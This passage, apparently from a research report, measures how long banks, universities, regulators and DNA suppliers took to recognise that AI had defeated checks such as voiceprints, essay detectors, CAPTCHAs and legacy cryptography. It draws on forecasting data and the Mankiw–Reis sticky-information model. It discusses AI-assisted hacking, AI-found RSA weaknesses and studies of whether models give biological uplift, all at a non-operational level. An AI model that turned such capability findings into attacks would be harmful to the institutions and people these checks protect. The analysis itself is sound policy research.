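In late August, more than 100 banks, technology firms and other companies published a letter predicting that AI-driven hacking would increase significantly within months, SiliconANGLE reported. Bailey then told G20 finance ministers that frontier AI was "the most immediate concern" for financial stability, according to CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets*.

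On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 7 a day in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published a count. A single break-in at a shared supplier could also produce many reports.

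On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). If September counts as the month when ordinary criminals got useful AI hacking tools, American officials warned the banks five months earlier. The date may be later still for the more advanced ability that Anthropic described in April, because the British agency considered the autumn attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar ones.

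The agency also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which suggests that supervisors had given the right advice in the spring. But the claim covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and an intruder using an unknown flaw is among the hardest to notice. It also implies that most victims had not followed advice that was years old.

Organisations can act fast when they have to, as they did over two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*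 (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). The quick response may have prevented it, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit on real sites than people feared. Site owners who might normally have taken weeks to install a patch acted within days. They had a specific flaw, a patch for it and a believable threat of attack that week, whereas the banks that Bessent and Powell warned in April had only the threat.

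### Old keys and unpublished findings

Banks can also be slow to replace technology that everybody agrees is weak. RSA is a widely used method of encrypting and signing data. Its security depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. In a 1024-bit key, that number has about 309 digits. Standards bodies deprecated keys of that size years ago, as computers grew more powerful, but some systems still use them.

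In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AI agents guided by human experts had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of the encryption, within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking such keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). Organisations that had followed the standards had nothing to fix. For the rest, the recognition lag was negative, because the risk was known years before AI found these weaknesses, but they had still not finished responding to it.

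Newer findings are harder to respond to because they are secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against people using their models to develop new attacks.

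Telling the defenders first worked well for DNA screening, where a few suppliers could repair their software within weeks. Cryptography is built into far more systems, and their owners can't start replacing a method until somebody tells them it is weak. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so its preference for secrecy may not match what a bank needs.

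Banks have one reason to begin without knowing the details, because Buch had already told them in the July letter that the move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers "must start now", even though it may take years. The first step in that work is to list where the bank uses each kind of encryption. A bank with such a list could also replace a method much faster if the laboratories' findings turned out to affect it.

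## What experts and the public believed, measured against results

Forecasts measure belief more directly than a supervisor's letter or a bank's web page does, because forecasters put a date or a probability on what AI will do, which other people can check later. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has collected such forecasts since 2022 from specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

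### A virology test that AI passed years early

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median specialist estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

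Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than they expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Ignorance of biology can't explain the error, since 78% of the specialists had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. AI had probably also reached a second threshold from the survey, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

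The test covers practical virology, meaning laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score does not show that a model would explain how to make a virus more dangerous. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 172 of the 279 questions require images and that experts got 21.1% of the text-only questions right. A model that scored 40% on those would almost double the experts' score but still get most of them wrong. No written test measures whether someone who received advice from a model could obtain the materials and make the procedure work by hand.

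The specialists' own figures implied that o3's result should have raised the estimated risk fivefold, but there is little sign that it did. Later in 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate was again 0.3%, even though the definition had been broadened slightly to include outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage.

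The specialists may not have heard about o3's result, which would mean that even the people best placed to notice it were slow to do so. Or the threshold may have seemed more alarming when they imagined it than when AI actually reached it. A specialist who expected AI to match virologists in 2032, and had to imagine it happening in early 2026, was probably picturing a world where AI was improving at everything much faster than expected. When o3 matched virologists, AI had not improved that quickly at everything else. The second explanation seems at least as likely, but the two surveys used different samples, so neither can be confirmed.

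Participants in the first study thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median specialist put the annual risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safety measures and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, a cut of almost 90% in the added risk. The American screening rules of November 2026 only partly meet the screening condition, because they don't cover private buyers.

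### Novices in a real laboratory

The forecasters in the second survey also predicted the result of an experiment, and they expected too much of AI. The nonprofit Active Site was running the randomised trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory, some with the internet alone and some with language models as well. The main question was how many would complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

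| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 of them, and Parry and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason for the differences between groups.

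The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. With 4 successes among 77 people, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 13%. They were less clearly wrong about how much AI helps. The superforecasters expected it to double the success rate, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of about a quarter to 2.6 times the internet group's rate. With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a doubling. Among participants who stayed to the end, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without.

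When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They seem to have been cautious because their earlier forecasts had proved too high. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, which are now well behind the best, so its result is weak evidence about what a novice could do today.

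### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's longest record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

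| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad figures are the easiest to interpret, because AI either reached the gold-medal standard or it didn't. An event that a forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries.

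The forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones, because the rapid improvement of language models lies behind all four results. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a one-in-32,000 chance of all four, and the specialists' figures about one in 500. Because the results share a cause, those odds make the forecasters look worse than they should.

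The same people expected too much of green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the mistake. Specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

Over all the resolved questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group's typical member beat a simple program that extended the existing trend. An institution could have done about as well by extending the trend itself as by hiring one of these forecasters. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than an individual's forecast, but it still did not clearly beat the trend.

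### The expert panel since 2025

In 2025 the institute began surveying a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), though formal validation could take several years.

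An early solution wouldn't make a 60% forecast for 2040 wrong. A December 2024 survey that Todd cites is a better test of expert judgment. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. If the September result holds up, their median was about 28 years too late. Todd, who sits on the institute's panel and has argued that AI is advancing quickly, had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

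Panellists also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult coding problems, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the experts had expected about two.

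The result is clearer for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions. Todd predicted that AI would answer 32% of them correctly by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel's. It answered 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80% success. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

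The experts' longer forecast is hard to reconcile with their shorter one. They expected the rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4, slightly more than one doubling, to take eight months. Reaching eight hours would take slightly more than one further doubling, but their median date for that was 2030, at least three years later. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent, but these suggest that many experts expected the trend to slow sharply as soon as the current year ended.

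Todd gives two explanations for his errors that may also apply to others. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result midway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% in two years, which will surprise anyone who dismissed the first doubling as only two percentage points.

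Forecasters did better on the economy. Most of them, Todd included, expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been little. A few people expected too much. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace described in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Todd also found that what AI company leaders predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months. He chose which forecasts to score, and his conclusion fits his earlier argument for fast progress, but the panel's published figures on benchmarks are consistent with it.

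Forecasters mostly underestimated AI on tests with an answer key, and were right or too optimistic about laboratory work and the economy. Voice checks, CAPTCHAs and take-home essays are much more like those tests, so an institution that depends on one of them should worry more about underestimating AI than about overestimating it.

In February 2026 the panel expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters "within the next few years", according to a summary quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By the summer, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably matched them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing new models with human forecasts collected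 once, in 2024.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots in a live contest by 0.26 points a question, well within chance. Individual people still took the top four places. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

### How far the public is from the specialists

The panel includes members of the public, and the institute has asked all three groups one of its questions twice. The question uses a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panellists say how likely AI is to reach each level by 2040, and the first two rows of the table give the average level they expected. The row on major harm comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's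 *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected level by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Expected level by 2040, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI does eight-hour tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
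| Chance of a major AI-driven harm by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

A major harm here means an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

The public expected less of AI than the experts did on every measure of capability or impact, but the gap varied a lot. The public's forecast of AI's time horizon at the end of 2026 was within half an hour of the experts' forecast. But the public expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks seven years later than the experts did, and nine years later than the superforecasters did. The institute probably gave panellists the current time horizon along with the question. If so, the near agreement on 2026 shows only that members of the public made sensible short-term forecasts once they had that figure. Without it, many might have guessed far less than 1.5 hours.

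The real gap may also be wider than the table shows. Many of the panel's public members are unusually engaged and had taken part in earlier research. The institute adjusts their answers to match the US population, but that can't fully correct for their willingness to take surveys about AI.

### Are beliefs splitting into two groups?

One explanation for the gap is that people's beliefs depend on how they use AI. A casual user asks a free chatbot harder and harder questions about a subject they know well until it makes a mistake, then decides it's a toy and stops testing it. Someone who uses AI every day at work learns what it does well, puts up with its mistakes and notices when a new model can do more. With each improvement, only the daily user's beliefs change, so the gap widens. Following AI research would have a similar effect to using AI every day.

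If this is right, the gap between people who pay attention to AI and everyone else should grow, and it did on the institute's repeated question. Experts' answers were 0.68 of a level above the public's in 2025 and 0.81 above in 2026, while superforecasters' answers went from 0.32 above the public's to 0.64. The public's answer barely changed over those nine months of rapid progress, and the gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed.

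The changes are small, though, compared with how much individuals' answers moved. About a quarter of participants changed their forecast by more than a whole level, 15% upward and 11% downward.

A difference in averages also isn't enough to show that opinion is split into two camps. If two groups of equal size each have bell-shaped opinions with the same spread, the combined distribution has two peaks only when the averages are more than two standard deviations apart. The gap here is 0.81 of a level, so the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.4 to produce two peaks. It is almost certainly higher, given how many people moved by a whole level between surveys. Opinion on this question looks more like a single wide hump, with specialists towards one end.

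The effect of personal use remains untested. Experts differ from the public in their training, jobs, reading and use of AI, and the institute's summaries do not break down the public's answers by use. A good test would give a random sample of people access to a leading model for a month, then ask them and a comparison group which of twenty tasks AI can do today. Researchers would know the right answers, so they could measure each person's error, which they can't do with surveys about AI's impact in 2040.

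Two groups may also be too few. In *VET*, Morris (2026) separates how people feel about AI from how well they think it works and how fast they expect it to improve. She identifies four common stories in the American media, which she calls hype, doom, denial and normalcy. The distinction helps explain why members of the public in the table were less likely than experts to expect AI to be good for the country, yet gave about half the experts' probability of a major AI-driven harm. People who mainly feared AI's power would presumably have given a higher figure.

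Their pessimism may instead concern everyday life. In the spring survey, 66.7% expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 39% expected it to make them worse at difficult decisions. Someone can believe both without thinking that AI is especially capable. Warning people that AI is bad would therefore repeat what many already think, without correcting their view of what it can do.

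### Telling cloned voices from real ones

Beliefs about voices are easier to test because the experimenter knows which are real. In a *PLoS One* study by Nadine Lavan of Queen Mary University of London and colleagues, participants tried to tell human voices from AI-generated ones across 80 samples. They judged cloned voices to be real 58% of the time and real voices to be real 62% of the time, according to PYMNTS's *AI Voices Are Now Indistinguishable From Humans, Experts Say*. PYMNTS does not report the number of listeners, so the precision of these percentages is unclear.

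If the check is a person listening, it misses 58% of clones and mistakes 38% of real voices for clones. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 10% chance that a caller is a clone, and the voice then sounds real. On these figures, the chance falls only to 9.4%. The employee has learned almost nothing from listening, but probably feels reassured.

Participants in the experiment knew that some of the voices were artificial, whereas an employee taking a call from the chief executive usually has no warning. A phone line also removes some of the detail that might expose a clone. Both differences make fakes harder to catch in practice. Familiarity might help employees, though, because the participants were judging strangers' voices rather than a colleague's. The frauds at Fideuram and in the United Arab Emirates give little reason to rely on this, since both victims knew the person being imitated.

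A single listening study can't show how people's ability to recognize cloned voices has changed over time. Researchers would have to play clones made in 2021, 2023 and 2025 to the same kind of audience to find out when human listeners stopped being a useful check.

### Bank customers who doubt their banks

In November 2026, 69% of British bank customers surveyed doubted that their bank could detect deepfake impersonation, according to SC Media UK's *British banking customers express concerns over AI deepfake security*. That month, Lloyds was still telling customers on its website that nobody else could get at their account information by voice. Most of the customers surveyed seem to have judged the risk of impersonation better than Lloyds did.

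The survey came from Digidentity, which sells identity checks and benefits when people distrust existing ones. SC Media UK reports neither the sample size nor the question wording. Asking customers whether they trust their bank to stop "AI deepfakes" is likely to produce more doubt than asking whether they feel safe using telephone banking. The 69% figure therefore probably overstates how many people would express doubt unprompted.

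Doubt can also be right by accident. *AI deepfakes trigger 'Great Trust Recession' online* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 people in Britain and the United States, run earlier in the year by iProov, another seller of identity checks. In it, 48% said they now doubted "almost everything" online because of AI-generated content. Someone who doubts everything will rightly distrust a check that AI can defeat, but will also distrust one that still works. Customers would show that they understood the difference if they trusted a call-back to a known number more than a familiar voice, but neither survey is known to have asked about that.

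Among respondents to Digidentity's survey, 53% thought that login codes sent by text message were no longer enough. That is close to the official American view, since NIST already restricts their use. More respondents, 80%, wanted banks to add deepfake detection to selfie checks. This may help, but the attacks on voice systems showed that a determined forger can design a fake to get past detection.

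Bank staff were worried much earlier. In another iProov survey, from 2020, more than three-quarters of security managers at financial companies were concerned about deepfake fraud, and 28% had done something about it, according to Biometric Update's *Survey shows cybersecurity experts see risk of deepfake fraud*. That was about three years before cheap voice cloning, so waiting may have been reasonable. But this survey and American Banker's from 2025 make it hard to blame banks' slowness on ignorance of the problem.

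Customers share the banks' doubts but may not accept the delay that acting on them would cause. In Digidentity's survey, 62% said they would accept at most two extra minutes for security checks. Hanging up, looking up the customer's number and calling back could easily take most of that time before anyone has discussed the payment.

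## How long the lags were and what explains them

Bank supervisors issued a warning about AI that finds software flaws roughly five months before ordinary criminals could use it. Lloyds Bank and Services Australia were still accepting voiceprints 45 months after anyone could clone a voice cheaply. Most of the other cases fall between these two.

The table gives the lags in months. "At least" marks a lag that had not ended as of the latest evidence, and a minus sign means the acknowledgement came before the capability was available.

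| Check and institution | Available | First public warning | Acknowledged | Withdrawn or repaired | Recognition lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voiceprints: Lloyds, Services Australia | Feb 2023 | Feb 2023 | No | No | At least 45 | Not begun |
| Voiceprints: NatWest | Feb 2023 | Feb 2023 | No | No | At least 39 | Not begun |
| Voiceprints: Australian Taxation Office | Feb 2023 | Feb 2023 | No | No | At least 35 | Not begun |
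| Familiar voice on payments: Fideuram | Feb 2023 | Oct 2021 | No | Unknown | At least 36 | Not begun |
| CAPTCHA image grids: website owners | Late 2024 | 2016 | Unknown | Often not | At least 20 for both lags together | Unknown |
| Spotting AI essays: Vanderbilt | Nov 2022 | Jan 2023 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2023 | 9 | 0 |
| Spotting AI essays: Australian Catholic University | Nov 2022 | Jan 2023 | By Mar 2024, internally | Mar 2025 | At most 16 | At least 12 |
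| Spotting AI essays: Waterloo | Nov 2022 | Jan 2023 | By Sept 2025 | Sept 2025 | About 34 | None known |
| Spotting AI essays: Curtin | Nov 2022 | Jan 2023 | By Sept 2025 | Jan 2026 | About 34 | About 4 |
| DNA screening: suppliers | Unknown | Dec 2024 | Oct 2023, privately | Within weeks | Unknown | Under 1 |
| DNA screening: US government | Unknown | Dec 2024 | Oct 2023, privately | New policy Nov 2026 | Unknown | 37 |
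| Slow patching: banks and their supervisors | Sept 2026 | Apr 2026 | Apr 2026 | Not finished | −5 | At least 8 |

Several of these dates are open to dispute. The CAPTCHA lag is the least certain and could be anything from under a year to about ten years. Fideuram's lag could be 52 months, each university's recognition lag could be seven months shorter, and Lloyds' 45 months could all be response lag. Supervisors had no head start if criminals could already do serious damage with the models on sale in early 2026.

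Ten institutions, counting the bank supervisors as one, have a measurable recognition lag. The median lag is at least 34 months. Redating the essay cases lowers that minimum to 31 months, and none of the other changes alone lowers it below 34.

### A model of slow updating

*Sticky Information Versus Sticky Prices* (Mankiw and Reis, 2002) uses a simple model of people acting on old information to explain why inflation responds so slowly to a change in monetary policy. It assumes that in each period a fixed fraction λ of firms learns the state of the economy and makes new plans, while the rest keep their old ones. Every firm has the same chance of updating, however long ago it last did so.

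If λ is a rate per month, the share of institutions that have updated after *t* months is

1 − e^(−λ*t*),

and the average delay is 1/λ. Mankiw and Reis set λ at 0.25 a quarter, so their firms update about once a year on average. If institutions noticed advances in AI at that pace, 63% would have noticed after a year and 98% after 45 months.

The universities fit this model fairly well. Vanderbilt and Waterloo used the same company's detector but acted 25 months apart, with no obvious reason for such a large gap. Chance could explain it, because random updating in the model produces delays whose standard deviation equals their average. Mankiw and Reis suggest that people think only once in a while because thinking takes time and effort. The end of a contract is a natural time to reconsider, and Baylor and Arcadia both let their detectors lapse when their contracts ended.

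Institutions in the model can also be out of date in the opposite direction. A university that studied detectors in 2023 and concluded that none worked would keep believing that until it next checked, however much detectors improved. Waterloo was still citing studies from 2023 and 2024 when it switched off its detector.

The public's beliefs about AI seem to move much more slowly than the model predicts. Mankiw and Reis describe work by Carroll, who found that the public closes almost exactly 25% of the gap between its inflation expectations and those of professional forecasters each quarter. At that rate, the public members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would have closed 58% of their gap with the experts in nine months, or about 0.4 of a level on the institute's scale of AI's impact. They moved by 0.07 of a level, which is under 4% of the gap a quarter and implies an average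 delay of about seven years. A change that small could be noise, though, and people who disagree with experts about 2040 are not necessarily behind them. Inflation figures also come out every month, so a mistaken belief about inflation is much easier to correct than one about AI's impact in 2040.

The model fails badly for the bank supervisors, because American, Canadian and British officials all responded within a week of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026. If their average delay were a year, each would have had less than a 2% chance of updating in any given week, and all three would have had about a one in 150,000 chance of doing so independently. They were obviously reacting to the same event. Mankiw and Reis concede that people think harder when circumstances change "in large and obvious ways", and Carroll found that the public caught up faster when there were more news stories about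 inflation.

Institutions also watch each other. If the updating rate rises from λ to λ + *βS*, where *S* is the share that have already updated and *β* measures how strongly their example influences the rest, updating starts slowly and then speeds up. In 2025, three of the four universities in the table dropped their detectors or announced that they would. That looks like the start of such an acceleration, although they may have been responding to the same evidence instead of copying one another.

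Watching others can delay action too. Each firm's preferred price in the model is

*p** = (1 − *α*)*p* + *αm*,

where *p* is the general price level and *m* is total spending in the economy. Mankiw and Reis set *α* at 0.1, so a firm that learns of a fall in spending barely changes its price until many other firms have learned of it as well. Inflation responds most strongly after seven quarters, even though the average firm updates after four. A bank that stops using voice recognition before its rivals makes its customers answer more questions on the phone, which gives it a similar reason to wait.

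Finally, an institution can have the information without drawing the conclusion. Mankiw and Reis remark that most people can easily find out what a central bank is doing but have trouble working out what it means. Lloyds knew about synthetic voices in February 2023 but disagreed with its critics about how much they mattered.

### Who pays, and what they can see

An institution has more reason to notice failures it has to pay for. Britain has tried this with authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims*. The limit is £85,000 a claim. The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime* reports that the regulator first proposed £415,000 but cut it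 after the industry objected.

The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated that the reimbursement rule cut losses by £73 million a year and prevented nearly 35,000 scams. The firms with the most fraud beforehand improved the most, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. Those firms could already read the same warnings about fraud before the rule took effect in October 2024, so a lack of information probably had not held them back.

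There are reasons for caution. The estimate depends on how well Frontier separated the rule's effect from an existing decline, because APP fraud fell by 20% in 2024 and the rule covered less than three months of that year. The prevented scams also average only about £2,100 each. The rule would not cover transfers like Fideuram's, because it excludes both business payments and international payments.

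One explanation for the lags is that institutions are slow to notice a failure when someone else bears the loss. CAPTCHAs fit this explanation better than Fideuram does, because visitors spend the time solving them and website owners hardly notice. Fideuram stood to lose its own money and still had no effective check.

How visible an institution's failures are to it seems to matter at least as much. When a cloned voice gets into an account, the system records an ordinary login, and when an AI essay fools a marker, the university records a good mark. But a student who is falsely accused has reason to complain. Vanderbilt switched off its detector largely because it could lead to false accusations, and ACU's troubles became public through students it had accused. The AI scripts that got past Reading's markers drew no complaints. Universities may therefore have learned that detectors wrongly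 flag honest students' work well before they learned how many AI essays they were marking.

Fideuram was bound to notice its own loss, but other banks could not learn from it until newspapers reported it seven months later.

### Replacements, suppliers and standards

The effort a replacement requires explains response lags better than recognition lags. Switching off a detector takes almost no work, and Vanderbilt did it in the month it acknowledged the problem. Replacing the take-home essay means designing and supervising new tasks, and the University of New England took 39 months to do it. DNA suppliers could update their software in weeks. CAPTCHAs are the exception, because many website owners kept the picture puzzles even though Google had offered a version without puzzles since 2018.

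Cost may also lengthen recognition lags, because an institution with no affordable replacement for a check has a reason not to admit that the check has failed. Services Australia, for example, has abolished its telephone PIN. If it now said that voiceprints were unsafe, it would have to send every caller to a member of staff or build a new check.

Suppliers' claims probably did more to get checks adopted than to keep them in use. Universities adopted Turnitin's detector quickly, but several dropped it while the company was still defending it. Google moved away from its own picture puzzles before many of its customers did.

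Slow standards explain part of the American government's delay over DNA. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that protecting a society against misuse requires many agencies to legislate, spend money and cooperate. American government does this badly, they say, because it has accumulated so many points at which somebody can block a decision. But a prompt standard would not necessarily have shortened the lags of the DNA suppliers or British banks. The suppliers repaired their software without waiting for a rule, and the banks kept voice recognition after NIST had banned it in its own guidelines.

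### Who gave the warning

DNA suppliers repaired their software within weeks of a private warning from two Microsoft researchers. When reporters publicly beat banks' voice checks, the banks replied with statements of confidence. The DNA suppliers had test results they could use and people to work with, while the banks had a news story about one account.

Many warnings also come from people with something to sell, as Altman's did. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026), which reported the Fideuram case, included a warning about deepfakes from identifAI, which sells software to detect them. Bank security staff hear such warnings constantly and can't act on them all.

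A warning can still work when its source has a commercial interest. Officials took Anthropic's warning seriously in April 2026 and passed it on to banks they supervise, which find it much harder to ignore the chairman of the Federal Reserve than a reporter.

With so few cases, almost all of these explanations have some support. Invisible failures best explain the long recognition lags, and replacement costs best explain the response lags. The messenger's effect is harder to isolate because the warnings from powerful people were also about the largest dangers.

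### Two older checks: MD5 and SHA-1

Hash functions are an example from before modern AI of how long institutions kept using a defeated check. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which stands in for the file when somebody signs it digitally. If a forger can make two files with the same hash, called a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2^(*k*/2) attempts for a hash of *k* bits, or 2⁸⁰ for the 160-bit function SHA-1. Once somebody finds a faster way, the function is weaker than its designers intended.

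| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 1991 | 1995 |
| First published weakness | 1993 | February 2005 |
| First public collision | 2004 | February 2017 |
| Late use | Network login protocol in 2024 | US government deadline of December 2030 |

In *MD5 considered harmful today*, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) used MD5 collisions to forge a certificate that let them impersonate any secure website. All common browsers accepted it. Six of the companies that issue certificates were still using MD5, at least four years after the first collision. Finney (2008), in a mailing-list message with the same title, quoted figures showing that about 9,000 of the 30,000 certificates the team had collected relied on MD5. One company, RapidSSL, had issued 97% of those, so most of the remaining exposure came from one firm's failure to change.

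MD5 lasted far longer in RADIUS, a protocol that controls who can log in to routers and other network equipment. *RADIUS/UDP vulnerable to improved MD5 collision attack* (Goldberg, Haller and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could exploit MD5 to gain control of such equipment. Old devices are hard to upgrade, and the body that sets internet standards still classed the safer version of the protocol as "experimental". Until then, nobody had published a working attack on RADIUS through MD5, so operators could believe that the weakness didn't affect them.

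Official recognition came early for SHA-1. In February 2005, *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1* (Schneier, 2005) reported the first attack faster than trial and error. Thirteen months later, NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical and to use SHA-1's successors after 2010, according to NIST's policy history (2022). That deadline slipped, and NIST disallowed SHA-1 for signatures at the end of 2013, according to its *Research Results on SHA-1 Collisions* (2017).

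Google (2017) announced the first practical SHA-1 collision in February 2017, three years after its Chrome team had said it would phase out the algorithm. NIST had recognized the problem about 11 years before that collision, so its recognition lag was about minus 11 years. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST to Scrap SHA-1 Algorithm by 2030* reports that NIST gave companies eight years from December 2022 to submit products without SHA-1, so its response won't be complete until the end of 2030.

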